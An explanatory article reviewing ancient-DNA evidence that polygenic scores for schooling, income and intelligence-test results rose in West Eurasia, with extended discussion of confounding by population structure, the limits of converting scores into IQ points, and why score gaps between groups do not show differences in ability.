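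The evidence that selection accelerated comes mainly from immune and metabolic traits, which were under clearly stronger selection in the Bronze Age than before. The same comparison showed no increase for psychiatric and neurological traits and only a borderline increase for behavioural traits.

### Adding up thousands of variants

To look for selection on traits with many genetic causes, Akbari and colleagues examined whether the variants that raise a trait today tended to become more common together. They took variants and their effects from 563 GWAS of people with European ancestry, and ran three tests for each trait:

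- They calculated a polygenic score for everyone in the data and estimated how fast the average rose or fell.
- They repeated this using only the direction of each variant's effect and ignoring its size, so that a few badly estimated effects couldn't dominate the result.
- They measured the correlation, across the genome, between the variants' effects on the trait and their selection coefficients.

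The first test uses the equation

$$y_i = \alpha + \gamma t_i + g_i + e_i$$

where $y_i$ is a person's polygenic score, $g_i$ is again the part that relatedness explains and $e_i$ is random error. The result, $\gamma$, is the change over 10,000 years, measured in SDs of the score among the living people in the study. To find out how large $\gamma$ could become by chance, the researchers also gave the variants' effects random directions, 100 times for each trait, and corrected the results accordingly.

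After correction for the number of traits, 44 of the 563 GWAS gave significant results on all three tests. They include these:

| Polygenic score for | Change per 10,000 years (SD) | Change using only direction of effect (SD) | Correlation with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-test results | +0.74 ± 0.12 | +0.70 ± 0.13 | +0.13 |
| Household income | +1.12 ± 0.12 | +1.20 ± 0.13 | +0.22 |
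| Years of schooling | +0.63 ± 0.13 | +0.57 ± 0.13 | +0.15 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 ± 0.12 | −0.79 ± 0.12 | −0.18 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 ± 0.13 | −0.97 ± 0.13 | −0.14 |
| Walking pace | +0.87 ± 0.13 | +0.96 ± 0.13 | +0.16 |

The margins are standard errors, so the 95% range for the intelligence-test score is about 0.5 to 1.0 SD. The Dwarkesh Podcast's summary rounds the 0.74 SD estimate up to roughly a full SD. The estimate is in SDs of the polygenic score, which predicts only a small part of the differences in people's test results, so it doesn't mean that intelligence rose by 0.74 SD.

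The three tests agree closely, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 between their results across all traits. But they use the same ancient genomes and the same GWAS, so passing all three is much weaker evidence than three independent studies would be.

The signals for intelligence-test results, income and schooling are spread across hundreds of loci. Akbari and colleagues removed the most influential loci one at a time, recalculating the results as they went, and had to drop between 449 and 1,056 before these signals stopped being significant. For skin colour, dropping 79 was enough. Selection on a handful of genes for their effects on other traits is therefore unlikely to explain the signals. However, errors from population structure would also spread across hundreds of loci, so this check can't rule them out.

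### When did the scores rise?

Akbari and colleagues repeated the analysis in overlapping windows of 2,000 years. The scores for intelligence-test results, income and schooling rose mostly before about 2,000 years ago, and since then the estimated effect of selection has been close to zero. In Iceland, the schooling score fell during the last century.

On the podcast, Reich says that selection on the intelligence-test score was strongest between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, though he also gives the peak as 5,000 to 2,000 years ago. The data don't allow a much more precise date, because a short burst of selection 3,000 years ago would raise the estimate in every time window that contained it, and so would look like a much longer episode.

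Reich also describes the peak as having "a two standard deviation strength". It would be easy to conclude that the score rose by 2 SD in those 2,000 years, but he is giving a rate per 10,000 years. The actual rise at that rate would be

$$\frac{2\ \text{SD}}{10{,}000\ \text{years}} \times 2{,}000\ \text{years} = 0.4\ \text{SD}$$

That is a little over half of the 0.74 SD for the whole 10,000 years, so much of the rise probably happened before the peak. These shares are rough because each window contains only part of the data.

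The timing of the peak helps rule out one technical error. Researchers use different methods to read DNA from living people and from ancient bones, and a systematic difference between the methods could look like a trend over time. Such a difference can't have produced the peak, because the window from 4,000 to 2,000 years ago includes no DNA from living people.

### Could migration still explain the result?

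Migration changed average genetic scores for intelligence-test performance far more than did the selection that Akbari and colleagues estimate. According to Reich, Europe's hunter-gatherers averaged 3 SD below the modern mean, while the early farmers who replaced most of them averaged about the modern mean. The steppe herders who arrived later averaged lower than the farmers.

These gaps are poor evidence about the abilities of ancient peoples, because polygenic scores are unreliable for comparing groups with different ancestry. They are also a serious problem for measuring selection. If the correction for ancestry left even a quarter of a 3 SD shift in place, that alone could produce a rise of 0.75 SD without any selection.

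Height provided a test of the correction for ancestry. Before applying it, the researchers found a highly significant change in the height score over time ($P = 7 \times 10^{-159}$), but afterwards they found no significant change ($P = 0.21$). Irving-Pease and colleagues likewise linked the height difference between northern and southern Europe to steppe ancestry rather than selection. The correction can therefore remove a very large false signal, though it might work less well for a trait whose GWAS has different errors.

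In a more demanding check, Akbari and colleagues used East Asian estimates of genetic effects on schooling and found the same trend in the ancient West Eurasians. Population structure can also distort an East Asian GWAS, but it will affect different variants, because ancestry within East Asia varies in ways unrelated to ancestry in ancient Europe. The $P$ values for the three tests were $7.3 \times 10^{-5}$, $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$ and $3.9 \times 10^{-12}$. Of the 31 traits they checked, only schooling passed all three tests after correction for the number of traits. This is the best evidence that the signal isn't an artefact of European population structure.

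The tests gave weaker results when they used effects estimated from family data, which population structure can't distort. The three tests for schooling had $P$ values of 0.027, 0.016 and 0.029. Each would be significant alone, but correcting for the 34 traits in this check would require a value below about 0.0015. The family studies were small, with a median of about 13,000 people, so even a real effect could easily have given such weak results. These results agree with the main finding but add little support to it.

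Akbari and colleagues focused these checks on schooling because it had the largest GWAS. Support for the intelligence-test score is therefore less direct. It depends partly on many of the same variants being associated with both schooling and test results.

The researchers also simulated European history, including migrations and the removal of harmful mutations. Simulations without directional selection produced no false polygenic signals. This is reassuring about the kinds of error the researchers included, but the simulations could not reveal kinds they hadn't thought of.

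Together, the checks make it likely that selection favoured variants associated with more schooling today. The size of the change is less certain, because a small remaining error in the ancestry correction could alter the estimate without removing the signal.

### Earlier studies and independent evidence

Earlier ancient-DNA studies of cognitive scores gave mixed results. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* (Kuijpers and colleagues, 2022) found that scores stayed flat or fell slightly between the Early Upper Palaeolithic, more than 30,000 years ago, and the Neolithic, when farming began. Most of that period came before the rise that Akbari and colleagues found, so both results can be right.

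Piffer and Kirkegaard (2024), in *Evolutionary Trends of Polygenic Scores in European Populations*, claimed that selection had raised scores for education, IQ and social status over the past 12,000 years. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* compared the scores of 3,244 ancient West Eurasians with when they lived. The score for general cognition rose over time, but a score built from rapidly evolved stretches of DNA linked to language stayed the same. Both studies found the same direction of change as the Harvard team, but they probably used many of the same published genomes, so they don't independently confirm its result. A correlation between scores and dates also can't distinguish selection from migration unless it is corrected for ancestry.

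*Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* found no overall selection on dyslexia variants in the past 15,000 years ($P = 0.19$). The test used only 104 variants, so it could easily have missed a change spread over many hundreds. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings about schooling, even though reading ability and schooling are closely tied.

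Among polygenic traits, skin colour has the best evidence of selection from separate studies. Ju and Mathieson, in *The evolution of skin pigmentation-associated variation in West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 1,158 ancient people and found a fall in the score for dark skin that changes in ancestry couldn't explain. Akbari and colleagues found the same trend, at 1.80 SD per 10,000 years. This agreement is little help in judging the cognitive results, because one gene accounts for about half of the change in skin colour and no single gene has a comparable effect on intelligence.

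*Inferring intelligence of ancient people based on modern genomic studies* tried to infer IQ scores for individuals from the Jomon culture of Japan and the Afanasievo culture of Siberia, using a polygenic score that explains about 5.2% of the variation in intelligence among living people. Even if the score were equally accurate for ancient people, the typical error would be 14.6 IQ points, compared with 15 from guessing 100 for everyone. Polygenic scores can still reveal a trend when averaged over thousands of people.

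Earlier single-variant scans are another reason for caution. Five of these scans reported 38 different loci outside the HLA region, but only 18 of the loci passed the threshold used by Akbari and colleagues. They attribute most of the failures to migration that the earlier researchers hadn't fully corrected for, although those researchers also believed they had controlled for ancestry.

Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, separately scanned DNA from 7,244 people from Europe, East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the Americas. They found 31 significant signals, with considerable overlap between regions, compared with 479 in the Harvard study. They had less than half as many people, divided them among five regions and used different methods, so a lower count was likely even if the Harvard estimate is right. Their signals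 concern individual loci, so they neither confirm nor contradict the rise in cognitive scores.

Other teams can rerun the Harvard analysis because Akbari and colleagues released the genomes, estimated dates and code. The most useful re-analysis would change the correction for ancestry and see whether the scores still rise. Outsiders can't yet check whether the rise holds at individual burial sites, because the public data list only one of five broad regions for each newly reported person. The team plans to publish the archaeological details in later studies and has placed them in an archive that will open in 2041.

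## Does the genetic signal mean that people became more intelligent?

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel took the rise in the intelligence-test score to mean that selection had moved the median person up to the 85th percentile on something like intelligence. That treats an SD of the polygenic score as if it were an SD of ability. Getting from a higher score to higher ability takes three assumptions:

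1. The score measures causes of ability, rather than ancestry or upbringing.
2. Those causes worked in ancient settings as they do today.
3. Selection acted on ability itself, rather than on another trait that shares some of its variants.

### How the evidence for selection on height collapsed

Geneticists have already been wrong about what a score for height measures, and height is much easier to measure than intelligence. From 2012, several teams reported that variants associated with tallness were more common in northern than in southern Europe, and that drift couldn't explain the difference. Northern Europeans are taller on average, so the result looked plausible, and the statistical evidence seemed overwhelming. One team reported a $P$ value of $10^{-74}$, according to *Why structure matters* (Barton, Hermisson and Nordborg, 2019).

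Most of these teams took their estimates of genetic effects from GIANT, a project that pooled 79 GWAS with a total of about 253,000 participants of European ancestry. Two groups later repeated the work with estimates from the UK Biobank, whose participants have more uniform ancestry. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak and colleagues, 2019) found that the signals became much weaker or disappeared. Most of the earlier papers with strong signals had reported $P$ values below $10^{-5}$, whereas the new values were generally above $10^{-3}$. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail, Maier and colleagues, including Reich, 2019) found that even the ranking of populations by predicted height depended on which GWAS they used.

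The error came from population structure. If northerners are taller partly because of their diet, a GWAS will attribute slightly too much height to any variant that is more common in the north, and these errors add up over many variants. Suppose a score contains 1,000 independent variants with equal effects and frequencies near 50%, and each variant's frequency differs by 2 percentage points between north and south. Without bias, about half of the height-increasing variants are more common in the north, and the differences mostly cancel. If a slight bias raises that share to 55%, the average score is 0.18 SD higher in the north than in the south. With 10,000 variants, it is 0.57 SD higher.

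Sohail and colleagues found that the two sets of estimates otherwise agreed closely, with a genetic correlation of 0.94. A GWAS can therefore be nearly right about why individuals differ and still lead to false conclusions about populations.

Several earlier teams had tried to avoid this problem by checking their results with data on siblings, who share the same ancestry. But the main set of sibling estimates contained a computational error that reintroduced bias from population structure. Its producers released a corrected version in 2018, and Berg and colleagues found that the signal disappeared in the corrected estimates too.

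Some selection on height may still have occurred. Researchers have tested this by checking whether variants more strongly associated with height also show signs of having spread in Britain during the last 2,000 years. Sohail and colleagues found a correlation of 0.078 using the GIANT estimates of those associations and no significant correlation using the UK Biobank estimates. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, a later and larger analysis of siblings, found a correlation of 0.012, with a 95% range of 0.003 to 0.020. If that result is right, the signal of selection is real but far smaller than geneticists once believed.

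### Does the score measure causes of ability?

Akbari and colleagues knew about the height episode, and their correction for ancestry removes the false height signal. But estimates of genetic effects on cognition appear to be less reliable than those on height. The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* describes a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues that compared ordinary GWAS estimates with estimates from families. About 10% of the estimated effect for height was unrelated to the family estimates, compared with over 60% for cognitive performance. This unrelated portion probably reflected some kind of confounding.

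A 2025 study by Smith and colleagues, also described in The Infinitesimal, linked part of this discrepancy for schooling to ancestry differences between northern and southern Europe. It also found traces of the same error in ancient DNA. The East Asian check is particularly important because ancestry differences within Europe can't have produced the East Asian estimates. The problem also varies between scores. For example, the commercial score tested in 2026 kept most of its effect in comparisons between siblings.

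Upbringing can also enter a score through what geneticists call indirect effects. Suppose a variant makes parents more likely to read to their children. Children who inherit it will tend to do better at school, but so will their brothers and sisters who didn't inherit it. If each copy that a child carries has a direct effect $d$, and each copy that a parent carries has an effect $\eta$ through the home, an ordinary GWAS measures

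$$\beta = d + \eta$$

If a variant has a direct effect of $d = 0.06$ and an indirect effect, through the parents' behaviour, of $\eta = 0.04$, the GWAS estimate is 0.10, and 40% of it is indirect. A comparison between siblings recovers only the direct 0.06. Genes do cause the indirect effect, but it depends on what parents do for their children. A variant that makes modern parents buy books can't have had that effect before writing existed.

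Researchers can isolate indirect effects by studying the variants that parents carry but don't pass on. Akbari and colleagues built a score for schooling from such variants and ran three tests for selection on it. One test gave a signal ($P = 0.009$), but the other two did not ($P = 0.92$ and $0.945$). The score for direct effects gave weak signals on all three tests, so indirect effects don't seem to account for the whole trend. However, these family studies are too small for a firm conclusion.

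### Would the same variants have worked in the Bronze Age?

*Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* (Kleman, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a score is less accurate the more genetically distant people are from those in the original GWAS. One reason is that many variants in a score are only markers for causal ones nearby. Suppose that in modern Britain, 90% of gene copies with a certain marker also carry the causal variant, compared with 10% of copies without the marker. If the figures in an ancient population were 60% and 40%, the marker would have predicted only a quarter as much there.

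The review *Quantitative Human Paleogenetics* warns that many of the problems with polygenic scores are especially serious for ancient genomes. Poor markers alone would usually obscure a real trend rather than create a false one, but they make its size harder to estimate.

A change in surroundings could matter more, because it can alter what a causal variant does. For example, a variant that makes children more willing to sit through lessons would lead to more schooling today, and schooling improves test results. In a village without a school, the same variant might have had no effect on anyone's reasoning. Other variants might improve memory or speed of learning in almost any setting, including the Bronze Age. Nobody knows how much of the score comes from each kind.

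The East Asian check doesn't help here, because it shows only that many of the same variants are associated with longer schooling in two distant parts of the modern world, both of which have schools. Akbari and colleagues point out that test results, household income and years of schooling are relevant only to modern societies, and that nobody could have measured them in the preliterate societies where most of the selection took place.

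### What trait did selection favour?

Akbari and colleagues tested whether selection had favoured thinking ability or other traits that keep people in school, such as persistence. Geneticists can split the genetic effects on schooling into a cognitive part, which also affects test performance, and a non-cognitive remainder. Both parts showed significant signals of selection, and the team couldn't detect a difference between them. The result is compatible with selection on ability, on the other traits, or on both.

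They also tested brain volume and found no sign of selection. This looks like evidence against a rise in intelligence, but it is weak. If selection acts on only one trait, the score for a related trait should move by roughly

$$\Delta_{\text{related}} = r \times \Delta_{\text{target}}$$

where $r$ is the genetic correlation between the traits. Brain volume has a correlation of 0.26 with schooling, and the schooling score rose by 0.63 SD, so the expected rise for brain volume is only 0.16 SD. For most of the traits that the team highlighted, the standard error was about 0.13 SD. A test with that precision would usually miss so small a change.

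Selection against body fat is a more serious alternative explanation. Akbari and colleagues warn that the variants behind the higher scores for intelligence, income and schooling overlap heavily with those that lower body fat and other risk factors for type 2 diabetes. The body-fat score fell by 1.04 SD, while the intelligence score rose by 0.74 SD. By the same formula, selection against body fat could explain that entire rise if the correlation between body fat and intelligence were about −0.7, but only part of it if the correlation were weaker.

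Some of the overlap may come from how people choose partners, rather than from variants that affect both traits. If well-educated people tend to marry slim people, their children inherit both sets of variants, and the two traits become genetically correlated in the population. Akbari and colleagues note that this could inflate their correlations.

The income score raises a similar difficulty. It rose by 1.12 SD, more than the intelligence score did, and selection on intelligence alone shouldn't have that effect. Either selection acted partly on something else that is associated with high income today, or the intelligence score contains more random error and so captures less of the true change.

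Reich suggests that selection favoured people who had children later and invested more in each one. He notes on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the genetic predictor of schooling is strongly correlated with women's age at first birth, as well as with obesity and walking pace. He speculates that a general tendency to plan ahead and put off rewards could link these traits. Having few children and giving each a better start might have worked better in some periods, and having many children might have worked better in times of plenty.

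Reich cites a 2017 study from Iceland that found the schooling score fell by about 0.1 SD within a century. He says the relationship with schooling disappears after controlling for women's age at first birth. A fall of 0.1 SD per century is about 16 times as fast as the long-term rise that Akbari and colleagues estimate, so selection of this kind can't have continued in one direction for very long.

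The 2026 ancient-DNA data give Reich's account a little support. Traits connected with reproduction and the timing of life events were under stronger selection in the Bronze Age than before ($Z = 2.54$), but the comparison covered only seven traits and doesn't show the direction of selection. Reich himself calls his account hand-waving, and the modern evidence for it is disputed. The Infinitesimal reports that in the family data of Tan and colleagues, variants for schooling were not significantly correlated with number of children, and variants for cognitive performance were positively correlated with it. The decline seen in ordinary scores may therefore be partly another effect of population structure.

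### How many IQ points is 0.74 SD?

When a trait and its polygenic score are both measured in SDs, the expected difference in the trait for each SD of the score equals the correlation between them. For example, in *Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype*, a polygenic score explained 31.6% of the variance in height, a correlation of $\sqrt{0.316} = 0.562$. People one SD higher on the score were 0.562 SDs taller on average, or 5.19 cm.

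For intelligence, suppose that the score has a correlation of 0.3 with ability and that heritability is 0.5. Both numbers are illustrative, and the results depend heavily on them. They also depend on what happened to the causal variants that the score doesn't capture:

| What changed | Calculation | Rise in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Only the part of ability that the score captures | 0.74 × 0.3 × 15 | about 3 |
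| All causal variants, in proportion to their effects | 0.74 × (0.5 ÷ 0.3) × 15 | about 18 |
| Variants that selection favoured for another trait | no fixed formula | possibly none |

The 18-point estimate assumes that the score is a rough measure of a larger genetic change. If heritability is 0.5, one SD of total genetic value equals $\sqrt{0.5} \times 15 = 10.6$ IQ points, and the score's correlation with total genetic value is $0.3 / \sqrt{0.5} = 0.42$. A rise of 0.74 SD in the score would then reflect a rise of 0.74 ÷ 0.42 = 1.74 SDs in genetic value, or about 18 points.

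A less accurate score makes this estimate larger because the score would capture less of the true change. With a correlation of 0.2 instead of 0.3, the first two rows become about 2 and 28 points; with 0.4, about 4 and 14. Statistical uncertainty in the 0.74 SD estimate widens each range.

The 18-point figure is right only if selection acted directly on ability and moved thousands of unmeasured variants in step with the measured ones. Something like this may have happened with skin colour, where Akbari and colleagues found changes consistent with selection on each variant in proportion to its effect. But it is much clearer that selection was acting on skin colour itself than that it was acting on ability.

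If selection favoured another trait, ability could still have risen as a side effect, because some variants affect both, but it might not have risen at all. Suppose selection favoured patience, and patience improves test results only by keeping people in school longer. The variants for patience would spread and raise the genetic score for intelligence, but nobody in a society without schools would reason any better. Selection for patience would not spread variants that affect reasoning but not patience.

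Ancient-DNA studies measure gene frequencies, and every figure in IQ points is inferred from those frequencies. These figures can't be checked against measured intelligence, because no one has measured the intelligence of a Bronze Age person. For height, archaeologists can at least compare genetic predictions with the lengths of bones.

### How far the environment alone can move scores

The figures in the table also assume that populations with ancient and modern gene frequencies grow up in the same environment. The environment can change test results far faster than selection can. James Flynn showed in 1984 that average IQ scores in the United States had risen by about 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Similar gains in many countries became known as the Flynn effect. Among young Dutch men, the average score on a military test of abstract patterns rose by about 20 points between 1952 and 1982.

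Selection at the average rate estimated by Akbari and colleagues would have moved the polygenic score by about 0.003 SD during the 46 years of Flynn's American data. Even if all causal variants moved in proportion, the gain would be less than a tenth of an IQ point. Almost all of the 14-point rise must therefore have come from the environment. Proposed causes include better nutrition, longer schooling, smaller families and greater familiarity with abstract problems, but researchers still disagree about how much each contributed.

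The gains were also much larger on abstract puzzles than on tests such as vocabulary and arithmetic. Many psychologists therefore doubt that general ability rose as much as the scores did. Even with test results from both periods, researchers can't assume that a rise in scores reflects an equal rise in ability.

Height has a similar history. Barton and colleagues note that average height increased in many countries during the last century, and that immigrants' children are often taller than relatives in the country their parents left. Environmental changes could also have worked against a genetic rise in ability. Akbari and colleagues mention skeletal evidence that early European farmers were poorly nourished. If hunger or disease held back children's development, people could have become less able on average while the genetic score went up.

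### Why score gaps between groups aren't gaps in ability

Converting raw score gaps into ability can give absurd results. Reich's figure puts the average score of Europe's hunter-gatherers 3 SD below the modern mean. The calculation that gave 18 points for the rise would give 75 points for this gap, implying an average IQ of 25. People with such severe disabilities couldn't have made their own tools and lived by hunting. The more cautious calculation gives 13.5 points, which isn't absurd, but nothing shows that either conversion is valid across groups with such different ancestry.

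A polygenic score built from a GWAS in one population is expected to differ among populations, because genetic drift alone changes the frequencies of the variants it adds up. *Reading tea leaves* (Coop 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary researcher who wants to show that genes partly explain why one group drinks more tea than another. A gap between the groups' scores therefore doesn't show that genes explain the difference in tea-drinking.

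Differences in gene frequency also do not imply a difference in the average genetic value of a trait. Suppose that two populations differ by 10 percentage points at each of 1,000 variants with equal effects and frequencies near 50%. Their averages will typically differ by about 0.3 SD if the differences are in random directions, but by about 9 SD if they all raise the trait in the same population. Kleman and colleagues simulated pairs of populations 1,000 generations after they separated, and found that the contribution of frequency differences to genetic variation was uncorrelated with the difference in average genetic value.

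A polygenic score contains only some of the relevant variants, measured with errors that differ between populations. The Infinitesimal tested how much this matters by calculating scores for five broad groups of living people. The first was a score for ADHD that barely predicted the condition, yet it still produced differences of close to one SD between groups. When the ordinary GWAS estimates were replaced with family estimates, four of the five groups moved from one side of the overall average to the other.

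He then did the same with a score for cognitive performance, which does have some predictive power. The group that ranked highest with ordinary estimates ranked in the middle with family estimates, and the order changed again when he altered one technical setting. Someone who wanted a particular ranking could probably find settings that produced it.

Geneticists can adjust scores statistically so that differences in ancestry no longer shift the averages, but the adjustment can remove real differences too. Kleman and colleagues applied a standard version of this adjustment to a score for skin colour, a trait with well-established genetic differences between populations, and the adjustment erased all of those differences. Neither adjusted nor unadjusted scores can therefore show whether two groups differ genetically in ability.

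Researchers can test whether plant strains differ genetically by growing them in the same field, so that any remaining difference in the average must be genetic. Kleman and colleagues point out that the equivalent experiment on people would be impractical and unethical. Living populations differ in schooling, health care, wealth and exposure to discrimination, and these differences often correlate with ancestry. The trend that Akbari and colleagues found avoids part of this problem because it is based on changes within many ancient populations, but it doesn't show whether any living population is more able than another.

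## Was the change gradual, and why had selection not gone further?

Gradualists think human cognition changed through many small shifts in the frequency of variants that people already carried, and that this continued into recent millennia. Some archaeologists have proposed that a single late mutation made modern behaviour possible. Many geneticists assumed that little changed afterwards, which is compatible with the single-mutation view. A few writers think inherited ability has fallen, because civilisation protects people who would once have died young or because people in large societies can rely on what others know.

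| View | Expected in genomes | Expected in fossils and artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradualist | Small shifts at thousands of variants, some of them recent | Slow brain growth and piecemeal new behaviour |
| Single late switch | A stretch of DNA that almost everyone inherits from one ancestor who lived within the last 100,000 years or so | A sudden change in behaviour about 50,000 years ago |
| Standstill | No trend in cognitive scores after correction for ancestry | New behaviour with purely cultural causes |
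| Decline | Falling scores or a build-up of harmful mutations | Possibly smaller brains |

### Brain growth and the search for a switch

Fossil skulls fit the gradualist view fairly well. *Australopithecus*, an early relative of modern humans, had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres some 3 million years ago, compared with a modern average of about 1,350. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel and colleagues, 2024) reports that brains grew gradually within species rather than jumping in size when new species appeared. Brains had reached roughly their present size by 300,000 years ago, but Neubauer and colleagues (2018) found that the rounded modern shape developed later, also gradually, between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

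This growth was extremely slow for a trait under selection. One SD of brain size among living people is about 10% of the average, so a threefold increase is about 11 SDs (ln 3 ÷ 0.1). Breeders predict the change per generation with

$$R = h^2 S$$

where $h^2$ is heritability and $S$ is how far the parents of the next generation are above the population average. If heritability is 0.5 and parents are only 0.01 SD above average, the trait rises by 0.005 SD a generation. An increase of 11 SDs then takes 2,200 generations, or about 64,000 years. The real increase took nearly fifty times as long, so selection for bigger brains was even weaker on average, or other pressures cancelled most of it.

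The argument for a late, sudden change comes mainly from archaeology. Representational art and bead necklaces became widespread between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, and tools began to change faster. The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that a mutation affecting the brain caused this change about 50,000 years ago. McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The Revolution That Wasn't*, replied that the change looks sudden mostly in Europe, where modern humans arrived late with a developed culture. In Africa the same behaviours appear one at a time over a much longer period. People in Kenya were using pigments and bringing in stone from at least 25 kilometres away about 300,000 years ago.

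Geneticists once considered *FOXP2*, a gene that affects speech, a promising candidate for the switch. A 2002 study suggested that its human form had spread within the last 200,000 years, but Neanderthals turned out to have the same changes in the protein. Atkinson and colleagues (2018) later analyzed more diverse genomes and found no sign of recent selection on the gene.

Mallick, Li and colleagues (2016), in *The Simons Genome Diversity Project*, searched more widely, using 300 genomes from 142 populations. When a strongly favoured mutation spreads to everyone (a selective sweep), the DNA around it spreads too, so almost any two people should have a recent common ancestor at that place in the genome. The researchers found no place where the great majority of pairs had a common ancestor within the last 100,000 years; the highest proportion was 68%.

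They also looked for places in the genome where all living people are similar but differ sharply from Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct group, and again found no strong signal. The scans could have missed a sweep, and they left out parts of the genome that are hard to read. Reich describes the result more strongly on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying the team found no common ancestor of nearly everyone within the last 400,000 to 500,000 years.

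The timing of population splits is also evidence against a late switch. Mallick and colleagues estimate that the ancestors of non-Africans and of the KhoeSan of southern Africa had largely separated by about 131,000 years ago, with a range of 82,000 to 173,000. A mutation that arose 50,000 years ago could have reached both groups only through later mixing. Reich notes that people from all these groups can go to college and do everything others do, and that there is no evidence of a key mutation that some groups lack.

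These results are strong evidence against one or a few decisive mutations, but they don't rule out small shifts in many existing variants. Mallick and colleagues think that new ways of life came first and that any genetic changes were a response to them.

The history of farming also suggests that people can have an ability long before they use it. People in several parts of the world began farming independently, all within the last 12,000 years, although their ancestors had separated tens of thousands of years earlier. Reich infers that their common ancestors already had the necessary abilities. Climate scientists have told him that the climate was unusually stable over the last 12,000 years, which may explain why farming began so late, but he finds it hard to believe that the period is so exceptional.

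### Earlier claims that evolution had sped up

Hawks and colleagues argued in *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007) that selection had sped up greatly during the last 40,000 years. They looked for long stretches of DNA that many people share, because a variant that has spread quickly is still surrounded by its original neighbouring DNA. They attributed the acceleration to larger populations, which produce more new mutations, including more useful ones.

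Later evidence supports the claim that selection accelerated more than it supports the proposed explanation. The 2026 ancient-DNA study supports faster selection in the Bronze Age, mainly on immune and metabolic traits. But Hernandez and colleagues (2011) found that complete sweeps by new mutations had been rare in recent human evolution, and the rise in cognitive scores came from variants that already existed.

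Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, who co-wrote the 2007 paper, extended its argument to personality and intelligence in *The 10,000 Year Explosion* (2009). They were right that farming did not end human evolution. The book also speculated about genetic differences in ability between living peoples, but a trend within ancient West Eurasian populations can't test that speculation.

In English wills from around 1600, the richest men had about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark argued that this difference spread the habits of the rich through English society, perhaps partly through genes, and helped bring about the Industrial Revolution.

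A rough calculation shows how large the genetic effect could have been. If each SD of wealth raises the number of surviving children by 20%, and wealth has a correlation of 0.15 with a genetic score, the average score rises by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 SD per generation. Over 600 years, or about 20 generations, that adds up to about 0.6 SD. A rise that large across Europe should have been visible in the ancient-DNA data, which show no sign of selection on the intelligence-test score in the last 2,000 years, but the study could have missed a rise confined to England.

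The correlation with wealth may also have been much lower. Abdellaoui, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*, point out that children in many past societies inherited their parents' status. If wealth depends mostly on birth, rich families can have more children without spreading genetic variants that help people become rich.

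### Have brains become smaller?

DeSilva and colleagues (2021) compiled measurements of nearly 1,000 skulls and concluded that human brains had shrunk quite suddenly about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies could share knowledge and decisions, and so no longer needed such large brains. They compared humans with ants, because some ants in species with large colonies and specialised workers have smaller brains.

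Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) re-examined the data and found no shrinkage. More than half of the skulls were from the last 100 years. Only 23 were from around the time of the supposed change, and those came from places as far apart as England, China and Mali. Complex societies arose at different times in these places, so a single date for the change makes little sense. DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that several other lines of evidence also point to smaller brains during the last 10,000 years.

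Whether brains shrank at all is therefore still in dispute, but the evidence for a sudden fall 3,000 years ago is weak. A fall at that date would also have come in the middle of the period when the genetic score for intelligence-test results was rising fastest. Both could have happened, because brain size is only loosely related to test results. If brains had shrunk by 100 cubic centimetres, or about 0.75 SD, a correlation of 0.25 with IQ would imply a loss of roughly 3 points. Even this estimate assumes that the correlation among living people also holds for changes over time, and smaller bodies would account for some of the shrinkage.

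A decline through harmful mutations is harder to test. Polygenic scores use common variants, but seriously harmful mutations are usually rare, so they might build up slowly without affecting the scores. Abdellaoui and colleagues report that selection has long removed damaging variants from thousands of genes, and that living people with rare damaging variants in these genes tend to have lower intelligence and less schooling. Anyone who argues for a long decline has to show that this selection became too weak to offset new mutations, and the ancient-DNA trends aren't evidence of that.

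### Gradual doesn't mean steady

The gradualist view is that each genetic step was small, which allows for changes in direction. Genetic scores for intelligence-test results and schooling rose in a burst, then stopped rising about 2,000 years ago. In the twentieth century, the schooling score began to fall in some countries.

The fall is best documented in Iceland. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, compared a polygenic score for schooling with the number of children that 109,120 people had. Each SD of the score went with 0.084 fewer children for women, who averaged 2.84, and 0.054 fewer for men, who averaged 2.73. Since each parent passes on half of a child's genes, the expected change in the average score per generation is

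$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{-0.084}{2.84}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{-0.054}{2.73}\right) \approx -0.025 \text{ SD}$$

That is about 0.009 SD per decade. People with high scores also had children later, which slows the spread of their genes and brings the estimate to 0.010.

The researchers checked this against the average scores of Icelanders born in different years. At first the decline looked nearly twice as fast, at 0.018 SD per decade, partly because the oldest participants had unusually high scores. People with high scores tend to live longer, and these participants had survived long enough to give DNA. Among people born from 1940 onward, who were mostly still alive, the decline was 0.012 SD per decade, close to the estimate from family size.

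Early parenthood accounted for the whole pattern. When births to women aged 21 or younger were excluded, the score had no relation to how many children women had. High-scoring women had fewer children in their twenties but made up for it after 30. Kong and colleagues, like Reich, think the score partly measures a tendency to plan ahead. It is only partly a measure of intelligence. The review *Genetic Overlap between General Cognitive Function and Schizophrenia* puts the genetic correlation between cognitive ability and schooling at just above 0.70. A correlation of 0.70 would mean that the two share about half of their genetic variance.

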